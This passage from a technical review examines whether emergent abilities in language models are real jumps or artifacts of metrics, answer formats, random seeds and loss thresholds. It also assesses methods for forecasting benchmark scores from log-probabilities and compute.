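where $q$ is the correct option's choice-normalized probability and 0 is the best possible result. They took the models below the size where accuracy starts to climb, averaged these models' scores on each question, and sorted the questions from easy to hard.

As compute increased, scores on the hard questions fell and then rose in a U-shaped curve, while scores on the easy questions rose, fell, and rose again. The two trends roughly offset each other among the smaller models, so the overall score hardly changed. It began to rise sharply at about the point where scores on the easy questions stopped falling, which on MMLU was at roughly $3\times10^{22}$ arithmetic operations of training compute.

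Wu and Lo suggest that hard questions contain a distraction that models learn before they learn the task. For example, one MMLU question asks where heat "doesn't flow from" according to the second law of thermodynamics. The correct answer is cold to hot without external energy. The smaller models gave this answer an average probability of 0.18, the lowest of the four options. They gave 0.29 to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be right without the negation. But they also gave 0.29 to "cold to hot ever", so overlooking the negation explains only part of the error.

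For the easy questions, Wu and Lo point to deep double descent, a known pattern in which a network's test error falls, rises and falls again as the network grows. On a question about what is made from cacao seeds, the probability of "chocolate" was 0.37, 0.71 and 0.32 for Pythia models with 70 million, 160 million and 1 billion parameters.

Sorting the questions by difficulty may create some of this pattern by itself. For example, a series of models might be unable to answer any of the questions but give the first option a probability of 0.25, then 0.55, then 0.25 again, and split the rest evenly among the other three. Questions whose answer is the first option would look easy, and their scores would trace an inverted U. All the others would look hard, and the probability of their correct option would fall from 0.25 to 0.15 and then return to 0.25. If the answers are spread evenly over the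 four positions, the average would stay at exactly 0.25 throughout. The scores would show opposing trends even though the models' knowledge of the answers never changed.

Rounding may also contribute. Wu and Lo ran their models in 16-bit arithmetic, and they print the option probabilities for twelve sample questions. For the smallest Pythia model, all twelve sets match log-probabilities that differ by exactly 0, 1 or 2. A typical set is 0.48, 0.17, 0.17 and 0.17, which matches one option leading three tied options by 1. For the next larger model, the log-probabilities differ in steps of 0.5. Unrounded log-probabilities would not be spaced so evenly, so the arithmetic has probably rounded them. With steps of 1, two options that should be almost tied can get probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. Some of the movement among the smallest models may therefore be numerical error.

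Other results in the paper support the view that the wrong options are responsible. When Wu and Lo used the correct option's unnormalized probability, scores on the arithmetic and Persian tasks no longer got worse with scale, and the sharp rise disappeared. These scores were easier to extrapolate but followed accuracy less closely. On MMLU, the flat stretch and the sharp rise remained even without normalization.

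The pattern was absent on ARC, HellaSwag and a story-understanding task, where performance improves steadily. When accuracy replaced the continuous score, the easy questions still showed an inverted U, but the U on the hard questions was no longer clear. Models got nearly all the hardest questions wrong at every size below the jump, so accuracy didn't reflect that they were becoming less distracted.

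Wu and Lo also tried to forecast accuracy from the pattern. They fitted separate curves to the easiest and hardest thirds of the questions, averaged the two, and converted the result into accuracy. On MMLU, this method predicted the rise, while an ordinary S-shaped curve fitted to the same small models did not. However, they had located the jump by hand on the full curve, and they chose how flexible to make the two fits based on the shapes they had already observed. More flexible curves gave poor forecasts. The method would be more convincing if it predicted a jump before anyone had observed it.

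### Scoring the answer's text or its letter

An evaluator also has to decide which text to score. *OLMES*, a standard for evaluating language models (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), illustrates the two usual formats with a question about what the Earth's core is mainly made of.

In the answer-text format, the prompt contains only the question. The evaluator scores "basalt", "iron", "magma" and "quartz" as separate continuations and picks the one with the best score. In the letter format, the prompt also lists the four options, labeled A to D, and the evaluator compares the probabilities of the four letters. Both formats produce multiple-choice accuracy. Switching between them changes the model's task, unlike switching from accuracy to the Brier score, which changes only how the result is scored.

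In the answer-text format, the result also depends on how the evaluator adjusts each answer's log-probability. Gu and colleagues compare four methods. The first uses the raw log-probability, and the second and third correct for length by dividing it by the number of tokens or characters. The fourth subtracts the log-probability that the same answer would have after only the word "Answer:", with no question, which helps when the right answer has unusual wording.

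Suppose "bathtub" has a log-probability of −3 after the question and "whirlpool bath" has −7. "Bathtub" scores higher, both in total and per character. If their log-probabilities without the question are −9 and −15, the question raised "bathtub" by 6 and "whirlpool bath" by 8, so the fourth method picks "whirlpool bath". The same model can therefore be marked right or wrong depending on the correction. Dividing by the number of characters can also raise scores by accident. It did so slightly for some models on a benchmark of yes-or-no questions, apparently because "yes" has one more letter than "no".

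The letter format avoids the length problem, but after working out which option is right, the model also has to connect that option to its letter, an extra skill that researchers call symbol binding. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) isolates this skill with questions that contain their own answer. For example, the model reads that corn is yellow, is asked what color corn is, and has to choose the letter next to "yellow".

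Every model Wiegreffe and colleagues tested could write the color itself 100% of the time after three examples, but some still failed to choose the right letter. They then tested saved versions of one OLMo model with 7 billion parameters. Between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps, its accuracy on the letter task rose from near chance to almost 100%, though it still did poorly on harder benchmarks. The right letter's lead over the others was small at that point and kept growing long after accuracy had reached its maximum.

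A model without this skill can score at chance even on questions whose answers it has learned. In *A Study on Large Language Models' Limitations in Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, Khatun and Brown (2024) found that 17 models, or 65% of those they tested, gave the highest probability to "A" on all or most questions. If the correct answers are spread evenly over four letters, a model that always picks A scores 25%.

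Evidence from inside the models also suggests that choosing an answer and finding its letter are separate processes. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of two models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. Right after the last option, the classifiers could already predict which option the model would choose. They could predict the letter only near the point where the model had to answer. When Wong and colleagues shuffled the letters but kept the options in place, the early signal followed the option and the late signal followed the letter.

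The log-probability of the right letter can also mislead, because it improves when a model merely learns to reply with a letter. If this raises the probability of each of the four letters from 0.0025 to 0.25, the right letter's log-probability improves from −6.0 to −1.4, while its choice-normalized probability stays at 0.25. A scaling curve would show a smooth and substantial improvement, although the model would still be guessing.

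Gu and colleagues compared answering by letter with answering by answer text on 15 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. On ARC Challenge, the eight weakest models were close to chance with letters but above it with answer text. The stronger models scored higher with letters. Llama3-70B, for example, scored 93.7% with letters and 69.0% with answer text. The answer-text format doesn't suit every question, because an option such as "none of the above" makes no sense when the prompt leaves out the other options.

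The same change happened within a single training run. Early in training, OLMo-7B-0424 scored above chance on MMLU when evaluated with answer text, but only at chance when evaluated with letters. After about 400 billion tokens, accuracy with letters began to rise and overtook accuracy with answer text, which leveled off. Evaluators almost always use letters for MMLU, so some of the emergence seen on that benchmark may come from models learning the format. Evaluating with answer text would have shown knowledge building up earlier.

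Mixing the formats can also distort comparisons. On a public leaderboard that used answer text, Llama2-13B scored 59.4% on ARC Challenge and Llama3-8B scored 60.2%, practically a tie. In Meta's own results, which used answer letters, the same models scored 67.6% and 78.6%. Both sets of results had the same benchmark name and the same number of worked examples in the prompt.

OLMES deals with this by running both formats and keeping the better score. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) follows the same rule. This rule measures models of very different strength fairly, but it makes the scaling curve harder to extrapolate. The curve uses answer-text scores for small models and letter scores for large ones, so it can bend upward where one format overtakes the other. A forecaster who had only the small models' scores would extend the answer-text curve, even though the large models' scores come from the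 letter format.

The better format also depends on the benchmark. *Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models from the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Mistral families without giving them any solved examples.

| Benchmark | Letter | Answer text |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 77.8% | 41.5% |
| MMLU | 63.6% | 40.1% |
| HellaSwag | 34.4% | 70.8% |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 60.3% | 78.0% |

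Scoring answer letters works better for questions such as "Which of the following is...?", which can't be answered without seeing the options. Scoring answer text works better when the task is to continue a passage, which is close to what language models do in pretraining. On HellaSwag, where guessing gives 25%, an evaluator using letters would conclude that these models had barely begun to learn the task. Lee and colleagues found that giving models up to ten solved examples narrowed the gaps between formats, but models often still did worse in the less suitable one.

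## Jumps that remain under continuous metrics

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo's rescoring argument assumes that the probabilities behind a score improve smoothly as models grow. The best support for this assumption is the trend in average loss. For example, *Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) fits a single power law to the losses of eight Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. After the loss floor is subtracted, the losses are typically within about 1% of the fitted curve.

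An average over so much text is a poor measure of any one skill. Suppose a skill affects one token in 100,000, and a model's probability for those tokens jumps from 0.01 to 0.90. The loss on those tokens falls by 4.5, but the average loss falls by only 0.000045. Eric Michaud and colleagues have proposed that a smooth loss curve is the sum of many such jumps. If they are right, individual abilities can appear suddenly while the loss falls smoothly, so the assumption has to be checked for each task.

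### Four meanings of "jump"

People who report a jump may be making any of four claims:

- A discontinuity: the curve has a gap that doesn't shrink, however closely spaced the models are.
- A steep but continuous rise: the score climbs quickly but passes through every value in between. If accuracy goes from 1% to 99% while model size doubles, a developer whose models are ten times apart in size can't tell this from a discontinuity.
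- A threshold in loss: scores stay at chance until the pretraining loss falls to a certain value and then start to improve, perhaps slowly.
- A change of mechanism: the model starts to work out its answers in a different way.

Evidence for one claim is often weak evidence for the others. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, notes that a model's behavior and internals need not change at the same time or equally abruptly. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, argues that disputes over metrics and loss thresholds miss the internal dynamics, which he considers the real subject. *From Approximation to Emergence* holds that the choice of metric or a mixture of tasks partly explains many reported jumps, but that some reflect real transitions.

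### A threshold in pretraining loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters. All the models used the same tokenizer and nearly the same design, and they trained on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. The team tested them on 12 benchmarks and plotted the scores against pretraining loss instead of model size.

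Wei and colleagues had already plotted MMLU scores against perplexity for Gopher and Chinchilla, but perplexity and compute were so closely correlated in those families that the plots looked much like plots against compute. Du and colleagues broke the correlation by varying model size and the amount of training data separately. Models with the same loss got about the same scores whatever their size, whereas plots against compute gave a separate curve for each size on most tasks.

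On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, they stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2 and then climbed gradually. These four were MMLU, the Chinese exam benchmark C-Eval, GSM8K and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. The paper describes this pattern with

$$\text{performance}=\begin{cases}f(L) & \text{if } L<\eta\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

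where chance counts as 0, $\eta$ is the threshold, and $f$ rises as the loss $L$ falls. Nothing in this definition requires a gap at $\eta$, and the gradual climb suggests that there isn't one. The result supports a threshold in loss, not a discontinuity.

A threshold in loss implies a threshold in model size. With the amount of training data fixed, the power law for loss gives

$$N_{\text{threshold}}=N_0\,(\eta-L_\infty)^{-1/\alpha},$$

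where $N_0$ is the size at which the loss is exactly 1 above its floor. This is hard to use for forecasting. With the illustrative $\alpha=0.05$, a 10% error in $\eta-L_\infty$ changes the predicted size roughly eightfold. A developer also needs models that have passed the threshold to find out where it is. Of the models in the study, 28 had at most 6 billion parameters and 500 billion training tokens, and they all ended up close to chance on the four benchmarks. Nothing in those scores indicated that improvement would begin at 2.2.

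The 2.2 threshold applies only to this training text and tokenizer. Du and colleagues couldn't look for a similar threshold in the open Pythia and LLaMA families, because the largest Pythia model doesn't beat chance on MMLU or GSM8K and Meta had not released intermediate versions of its LLaMA models.

It is unclear why a threshold should exist. Berti and colleagues describe one proposal, in which a model has limited capacity and uses that capacity where doing so reduces the loss most. Under this proposal, text dense with facts is "not worth learning" for a small model but becomes worth learning once the model is large enough.

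### What the continuous scores on MMLU measure

Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics, the Brier score and one they call CorrectChoiceProb. Both became better than chance at about the same loss as accuracy did. The Brier score had been improving before that, but only toward its chance level of 0.75.

The paper defines CorrectChoiceProb only in words, as the predicted probability of the correct answer, but it is probably the choice-normalized probability. The plots include a line for random guessing, which makes sense only if the options' probabilities sum to a fixed total, and the 0.75 baseline for the Brier score assumes that they sum to 1.

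If so, all three scores depend on the wrong options, and none measures whether the right answer's own log-probability improves smoothly. In 2023, Mengzhou Xia and colleagues found that this log-probability does improve smoothly on almost all BIG-Bench tasks. Du and colleagues reply that in Xia's data the wrong options also became more probable, and their probabilities separated from those of the right options only at the end of training. The same pattern had appeared in LaMDA, so the two findings are compatible.

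The results on MMLU do count against all-or-nothing scoring as the cause of the flat stretch. Suppose the right option's log-probability is higher than that of each of the three wrong options by $d$. The choice-normalized probability is then

$$q=\frac{e^{d}}{e^{d}+3},$$

which is 0.25 at $d=0$, 0.27 at $d=0.1$ and 0.29 at $d=0.2$. Even a small lead shows up immediately, unlike small improvements in a ten-token answer under exact match. MMLU also has 14,042 test questions, so accuracy near chance has a standard error of only about 0.4 percentage points. Models above the threshold were therefore not getting noticeably better at picking the right option, unless gains on some questions canceled losses on others, as Wu and Lo found for other models.

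The evidence from GSM8K is weaker because the only score was exact match on 1,319 problems, which can't detect progress at very low success rates.

The threshold on MMLU may also mark the point where models learn to answer with letters, as OLMo-7B-0424 did partway through its training. *IronLLM* (2026) compares two training runs on MMLU, C-Eval and a second Chinese exam benchmark, CMMLU. Early in training, scores based on the answers' text followed smooth curves that clearly separated the two runs. Scores based on the answers' letters stayed near 25%, and the two runs' curves kept crossing.

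The letter format is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Du and colleagues found that scores on RACE, a reading test with a prompt format similar to MMLU's, improved from the start. They suspect that MMLU is harder because it requires outside knowledge, while RACE provides an article that contains the answer.

### The kink in transliteration loss

LaMDA's loss on transliteration from the phonetic alphabet has a kink that, Wei wrote, breaks the trend and is hard to predict. The wrong options can't explain the kink, because the loss depends only on the probability of the reference answer. Wei wrote that the loss on arithmetic with modified rules looked somewhat smoother.

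An ordinary power law can't produce such a kink, because on a logarithmic size axis it falls quickly at first and then flattens. Any average of power laws with different exponents does the same. Here the loss started to fall faster at the model size where the task's scores began to rise, which is similar to the accelerated emergence that Hu and colleagues reported for pass rates.

The kink is good evidence against the claim that answer log-probabilities always improve predictably, but it doesn't show a discontinuity, since a curve can change slope without having a gap. The evidence for the kink also comes from very few models. Scores were still poor at 27 billion parameters, and LaMDA has only two larger models, with 68 and 137 billion. If each point on the curve comes from a single training run, one unusually good or bad run could create much of the kink.

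### Training the same model hundreds of times

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) measured how much such luck matters. They trained small transformers, the type of network used in most language models, and changed only the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the order of its training data. In their main experiment, they trained 200 models of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

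At many sizes the runs split into two clusters, one with high accuracy and one with low accuracy. Since exact match could have caused this, Zhao and colleagues also scored each answer by the largest loss on any of its tokens:

$$\text{error}=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\max_i\,\ell_i(x).$$

Here $X$ is the set of test answers and $\ell_i(x)$ is the loss on token $i$ of answer $x$, given the correct tokens before it. If an answer's tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the largest token loss is −ln 0.1 = 2.3.

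The largest token loss is a continuous score because each token's loss changes continuously with its probability. When one token overtakes another as the worst, their losses are equal, so the maximum can change slope there but can't jump. The score is closely related to exact match, because if the largest token loss is below 0.69, every correct token has a probability above 0.5, and greedy decoding gets the whole answer right.

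An average over the tokens would also be continuous, but it could hide the failure. If one token has a loss of 5 and forty others have a loss of 0.01, the average is only 0.13, even though the answer will almost certainly be wrong.

The two clusters remained under the continuous score, so exact match had not created them. On a second task, counting upward from one number to another, the failed runs were more spread out under the continuous score than under exact match.

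Two clusters of runs don't imply a discontinuity in the effect of model size. Suppose successful runs reach 90% accuracy, failed runs get 0%, and the chance of success rises gradually:

| Model size | Chance of success | Average accuracy | Most common result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 10% | 9% | 0% |
| 2× | 30% | 27% | 0% |
| 4× | 45% | 41% | 0% |
| 8× | 55% | 50% | 90% |
| 16× | 70% | 63% | 90% |
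| 32× | 90% | 81% | 90% |

A developer who trains one model of each size might record 0%, 0%, 90%, 0%, 90% and 90%. Each change between 0% and 90% reflects a real difference between two trained models, but the developer would be wrong to conclude that the ability becomes possible at 4×.

The addition models behaved much like this. Zhao and colleagues counted a run as successful if its accuracy was above 20%. The share of successful runs and their average accuracy both rose mostly gradually with model size, but the most common result jumped.

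The exception was that successful runs first appeared abruptly, when the network reached three layers or two attention heads per layer. (Attention heads work in parallel to draw information from earlier tokens.) Zhao and colleagues interpret this as the minimum capacity for the task. It is the best candidate for a discontinuity in their study, but 200 failures in 200 runs are compatible with a success rate of about 1.5%. The step from one head to two also doubled the width.

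Changes in the odds that a run succeeds can also explain curves that fall before they rise. On the counting task, average accuracy fell and then rose as the networks became wider. Wei had doubted that a different metric or plot would make such curves look smooth or predictable, but in this case the successful runs, separated from the failed ones, improved steadily with width.

To test a more realistic task, Zhao and colleagues took the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B, replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random weights, and trained it further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. With 5% MMLU questions, most runs scored near 0% because the models didn't give valid answers. With 10%, the runs split into a cluster near 0% and a cluster at 25% or above. With more than 20%, every run scored around chance or better. The MMLU losses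 of the 10% runs also formed clusters, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that their distribution had a single peak (p < 0.001). The distribution of losses on the training text had only one peak.

This shows that the loss on a benchmark can differ sharply between runs whose training loss is about the same. But the clusters mainly separate models that had relearned the answer format from models that hadn't, so they provide little evidence about sudden gains in knowledge. Restoring a partly erased model may also differ from training one from scratch.

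A grammar experiment gives a clearer idea of what the clusters can represent. The models had to turn sentences into questions, and their training examples fitted both a rule that moves the first auxiliary verb and a rule that moves the main one. In the test, the correct answers fitted only the second rule. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the correct question is "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" Most six-layer models got 100% and some got 0%, which suggests that each had learned one of the rules. This supports a difference in mechanism, although the evidence comes from the models' answers, not their internals.

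### Word formation in a very small model

Jumps can also occur during a single training run. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) trained a 3.6-million-parameter model to predict Shakespeare's text one character at a time, using five seeds, and sampled text from it at intervals. Although the loss stayed smooth throughout, the average length of correctly spelled words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters around steps 230 to 250, and the number of different misspelled words peaked and then fell sharply.

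Hong and Hong's experiment has the same two sources of artificial jumps as exact match, although they present their statistics as continuous measures that avoid the objection of Schaeffer and colleagues. The model wrote its text with greedy decoding, so a letter appeared only once it was the most likely one, and a word counted as correct only if all its letters were right.

Their main statistic has a further problem. They divided the text into windows of 21 words, counted the correct words in each window, and divided the variance of these counts by their mean. They did the same for incorrect words. At the transition the ratio for correct words fell from about 1, while the ratio for incorrect words rose toward 1, and they interpret this reversal as a sign of reorganization. But every word in a window is either correct or incorrect. If each word is correct with probability $s$, independently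 of the others, the ratios are

$$\frac{21\,s(1-s)}{21\,s}=1-s\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{21\,s(1-s)}{21\,(1-s)}=s.$$

When $s$ rises from 0.05 to 0.90, the first ratio falls from 0.95 to 0.10 and the second rises from 0.05 to 0.90. This reversal would happen in any model that learns to spell, whether suddenly or slowly.

The timing is also less precise than the 20-step range suggests, because growth in correct vocabulary sped up between steps 250 and 400. At most, the experiment supports a steep but continuous rise in the quality of generated text. It provides no evidence of a jump in the probabilities or a change of mechanism.

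### A change of mechanism

The best evidence of an internal change comes from Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They studied Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, using ten seeds per size and checkpoints from throughout training. In one task, the model reads a sequence such as "1 ... 9 1 ... 8" and must repeat the earlier pattern by continuing with 9.

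The probability of the correct token stayed very small for much of training, then rose sharply from one checkpoint to the next. The timing varied between seeds. Larger models learned the task earlier on average. All ten runs succeeded at 160 and 410 million parameters, while some smaller models never learned the task.

Baherwani and colleagues plot the probability and not its logarithm, but this can't easily explain a leap between neighboring versions. It could in principle make steady progress look flat, because a rise from 0.0001 to 0.001 is invisible on such a plot, although the log-probability improves by 2.3. But if the log-probability improved evenly over 50 versions while the probability went from 0.0001 to 0.5, the last step would raise the probability only from 0.42 to 0.50. The log-probability must therefore have improved much faster around the leap than before it.

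That contradicts the assumption that the probabilities behind a score always improve smoothly. But it doesn't establish a discontinuity, because the saved versions are 1,000 training steps apart and the probability may have risen continuously between them.

To find out what had changed, Baherwani and colleagues gave the last version before the jump the same prompt, but replaced only the attention patterns of 16 heads with those from the next version. This recovered most of the missing probability. Some of these heads had learned to look at the previous token and others to copy a token from earlier in the text, and the repetition task requires both. The older version could already do the rest of the computation once it attended to the right tokens.

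The random timing also helps explain the two clusters that Zhao and colleagues found. Suppose a run has the same small chance of learning the right attention pattern at every step. If the average time to learn it is twice the length of training, 39% of runs will have learned it by the end. That share rises to 63% if the average time equals the length of training, and to 86% if it is half the length of training. The finished models would fall into two groups, but the chance of learning the pattern would rise gradually as larger models learned faster.

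Baherwani and colleagues also built a task that shows why learning can be abrupt. A small transformer reads 16 bits and must predict 16 more, each of which depends on whether three particular input bits contain an odd or even number of ones. Knowing only two of the three bits doesn't help predict the answer, so a model that has found two scores no better than one that has found none, even under log-probability.

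The loss on this task stayed flat for long stretches and then dropped suddenly. Each drop came when the model learned which inputs determined one of the output bits. Biasing the model's attention toward the correct inputs made it learn the task smoothly and almost immediately. This is strong evidence that the search for the right inputs caused the flat stretches, at least for this task.

The experiments on language models covered only elementary skills in models with fewer than a billion parameters, mostly with one prompt per task. It is still unknown whether larger models learn harder skills in the same way.

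## Forecasting benchmark scores from log-probabilities

Log-probabilities are attractive to forecasters because they can be measured even in small models that get almost every question wrong. Forecasting a large model's benchmark score from them requires two assumptions. A smooth curve supports the first, that the large model's log-probability will fall on the same curve as the small models'. It doesn't support the second, that a given log-probability corresponds to the same benchmark score in large and small models.

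### The two-step method

The usual method deals with the two assumptions one at a time. Developers first fit a power law to the small models' answer loss, which is the negative log-probability of the correct answer, averaged over the benchmark:

$$\ell(C)=E+A\,C^{-\alpha}.$$

$C$ is the training compute and $E$ is the floor. They then fit an S-curve that converts answer loss into accuracy:

$$\text{accuracy}(\ell)=g+\frac{m-g}{1+e^{k(\ell-\ell_0)}}.$$

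Here $g$ is the accuracy of random guessing, $m$ is the highest accuracy a model can reach, $\ell_0$ is the loss at which accuracy is halfway between the two, and $k$ sets the steepness. To make a forecast, developers put the large model's compute into the first equation and the resulting loss into the second.

Suppose the answer loss has a floor of 0.4, and the part above the floor halves with every tenfold increase in compute. The table converts the loss into accuracy on a four-option test, using three S-curves that all pass through 38.7% at the second model.

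| Compute | Answer loss | Accuracy, $k=4$ | Accuracy, $k=5$ | Accuracy, $k=7$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 2.0 | 25.7% | 25.3% | 25.1% |
| 10× | 1.2 | 38.7% | 38.7% | 38.7% |
| 100× | 0.8 | 64% | 72% | 84% |
| 1,000× | 0.6 | 78% | 86% | 95% |

A developer who has trained only the first two models can't tell these curves apart. On the smallest model they differ by 0.6 points, which is less than the 1.4-point standard error for an accuracy near 25% on a test of 1,000 questions. For the largest model, the forecasts range from 78% to 95%, even though all three use exactly the right loss.

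Errors in the predicted loss add to this. On the middle curve, predicting a loss of 0.85 instead of 0.80 lowers the forecast from 72% to 67%. The same error at a loss of 2.0 would change the forecast by less than 0.1 percentage points, so forecasts are most sensitive to these errors where accuracy rises fastest.

Meta used the two-step method in 2024 for its Llama 3 models. It related training compute to the normalized log-probability of the correct choice, then used an S-curve to get accuracy, according to *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025). Meta's own paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, reports a forecast for ARC Challenge that spans about four orders of magnitude of compute and only slightly underestimates the largest model's score.

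That is a long way to extrapolate, but Meta had data for the upper part of the S-curve. It fitted the second step partly to its older Llama 2 models, which had used far more compute than the small models in the first step. In the example above, one older model with a loss of 0.7 would have done much to show which of the three curves was right. A developer working on an ability that no existing model has would not have such data.

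Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) developed the method into a procedure that uses a "ladder" of small models to make forecasts for overtrained models. Developers train these models on far more text than is optimal for the compute because a smaller model takes less compute to run. Compute alone predicts the loss of overtrained models poorly, so the first step uses model size and amount of data instead. The researchers made forecasts for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 4 trillion tokens and a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 5 trillion. Training the ladder took about 1% as much compute as training these two models.

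On four multiple-choice tasks, the forecasts for both models were within 2 percentage points of the measured accuracy. On four others, the average error was 6.9 points, which is too large to tell a good model from a slightly better one. The tasks with large errors often had noisy scores.

The two-step method helps only partly with abilities that seem to appear suddenly. Small models that score at chance are still useful for the first step, because their answer loss keeps falling. But the second step requires at least a few models on the rising part of the S-curve, beyond any threshold like the one Du and colleagues found on MMLU.

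### Reference solutions as a proxy

On a multiple-choice test, the correct option is an obvious thing to measure. When a model has to write its answer, developers must first decide which text's log-probability to use. GSM8K and MATH come with worked solutions, and the 2025 study of these two benchmarks by Schaeffer and colleagues uses the probability that a model gives to them. For $n$ problems, it defines

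$$G=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}P(\text{reference solution}_i\mid\text{problem}_i)$$

and fits

$$-\ln(\text{pass@}k)=\xi_0+K_0\,(-\ln G)^{\kappa}.$$

The constants $\xi_0$, $K_0$ and $\kappa$ have to be fitted separately for each number of attempts $k$.

$\ln G$ differs from the average log-probability of the answers because $G$ averages the probabilities before the logarithm is taken. Suppose a model gives one solution a probability of $10^{-10}$ and another $10^{-30}$. The average log-probability is −46, but $\ln G$ is −23.7, almost the same as if the second solution had a probability of zero. This proxy therefore depends mostly on the solutions with the highest probabilities.

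Schaeffer and colleagues compared this law with two others. One uses only training compute, and the other uses the number of parameters $N$ and training tokens $D$:

$$-\ln(\text{pass@}k)=E_0+C_0\,C^{-\alpha},$$

$$-\ln(\text{pass@}k)=\mathcal{E}_0+N_0\,N^{-\beta}+D_0\,D^{-\gamma}.$$

They fitted each law to the Pythia models trained with the least compute, then gradually added models trained with more and tracked how the constants changed. Each time, they used the fitted law to predict the pass rate of the largest model, which has 12 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens.

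The constants of the reference-solution law hardly changed over about five orders of magnitude of compute. Those of the other two laws became stable only when the fit included models within about 1.5 to 2.5 orders of magnitude of the target. A developer could therefore learn how reference probability relates to pass rate from models trained with about 100,000 times less compute than the target, but could not reliably estimate the constants of the compute law from models that small.

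Yet the reference-solution law was no better overall at predicting the largest model's pass rate. Its errors were slightly smaller for few attempts and slightly larger for many. Stable constants mean that adding models doesn't move the curve, but the target's pass rate can still differ from what the curve predicts. The law also needs the target's own reference probability as an input, which a developer can measure only after training the model. A real forecast would first have to predict that probability from compute, which brings back the problem the stable law seemed to avoid. Schaeffer and colleagues' view that the stability makes the proxy promising for long-range forecasts is plausible, but the comparable errors don't demonstrate it.

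With 10,000 attempts per problem, the compute law looks much worse. It needs models within a factor of about 30 of the target, and its relative error stays far above the 10% it reaches with one or 100 attempts. This is partly because the study measures relative error in $-\ln(\text{pass@}k)$. If pass@$k$ is 99%, $-\ln(\text{pass@}k)$ is 0.01, so a relative error of 50% means a forecast of 98.5% or 99.5%.

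The fitted floors are a reason to be careful about extrapolating much further. When the number of attempts $k$ is small, the compute law on GSM8K has a floor of about 2, which caps the pass rate at $e^{-2}$, or 14%, however much compute is used. The law with separate terms for parameters and tokens has a floor of 3.87, which caps it at 2%, although both laws fit the same Pythia models reasonably well. Later models solve nearly all of GSM8K, so neither ceiling is a limit of the task itself. As $k$ grows, both floors fall to zero and the laws no longer disagree about the ceiling.

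Schaeffer and colleagues also prove how the two laws are related. If a developer has a fixed budget $C=6ND$ and splits it in the best way between parameters and tokens, the part above the floor shrinks as

$$C^{-\beta\gamma/(\beta+\gamma)}.$$

With $\beta=\gamma=0.3$, the exponent is 0.15. A law in compute alone assumes that all the fitted models and the target split their compute between parameters and training tokens in much the same way. Suppose the two terms are equal at the best split. A model four times too large for its budget, trained on a quarter of the ideal number of tokens, would have 9% more loss above the floor. Losing over 40% of its compute would have the same effect, but the law would wrongly predict the same loss for it as for a model with the usual split.

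### Forecasting accuracy directly from compute

If errors in two steps compound, it may be better to take only one. Krajewski and colleagues leave out the proxy and fit a power law to the logarithm of accuracy itself:

$$-\ln Q=\frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}.$$

This law takes the logarithm of $Q$, the share of questions a model gets right, so it doesn't use the log-probabilities of answers. Solving for $Q$ gives $Q=\exp(-A\,C^{-\alpha})$, the same S-shaped curve as in the ten-token example, with compute in place of model size. OpenAI used a similar law to forecast GPT-4's coding performance, but took the logarithm for each problem before averaging.

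For multiple-choice tasks, Krajewski and colleagues first rescale accuracy so that guessing counts as zero:

$$Q'=\frac{Q-Q_{\text{random}}}{1-Q_{\text{random}}}.$$

Suppose two models with a tenfold difference in compute score 40% and 55% on a four-option test. Their accuracies, rescaled so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1, are 0.2 and 0.4. The negative logarithms of these are 1.61 and 0.92. If the negative logarithm shrinks by the same factor with the next tenfold increase in compute, it becomes 0.52, which corresponds to an accuracy of 70%.

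The study covers 130 training runs, with models of up to 17 billion parameters trained on up to 350 billion tokens. For the main test, every model was trained on 20 tokens per parameter. Krajewski and colleagues fitted the law to runs with at most $6\times10^{21}$ operations and predicted the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. They compared the law with a "broken" power law, a more flexible curve that can bend once.

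| Benchmark | Power law, error in points | Power law, relative error | Broken power law, error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 0.5 | 0.6% | 0.5 |
| ARC Challenge | 0.7 | 1.3% | 1.6 |
| ARC Easy | 1.9 | 2.4% | 5.6 |
| HellaSwag | 3.0 | 3.7% | 1.7 |
| LAMBADA (predicting a passage's last word) | 2.6 | 3.5% | 0.4 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 2.6 | 6.2% | 4.2 |
| GSM8K | 5.6 | 9.7% | 8.1 |
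| HumanEval | 1.7 | 5.1% | 2.9 |
| LBPP (programming) | 1.5 | 13.4% | 0.7 |
| Average of all 12 benchmarks | 2.0 | 4.7% | 2.5 |

The average relative error of 4.7% combines very different cases. The LBPP forecast is off by only 1.5 points, but its relative error is the largest because the models score low on that benchmark. The GSM8K forecast is off by 5.6 points. The simple law is not clearly the right shape, since it and the flexible curve each have the smaller error on six of the 12 benchmarks. Its advantage comes mostly from avoiding the flexible curve's larger errors.

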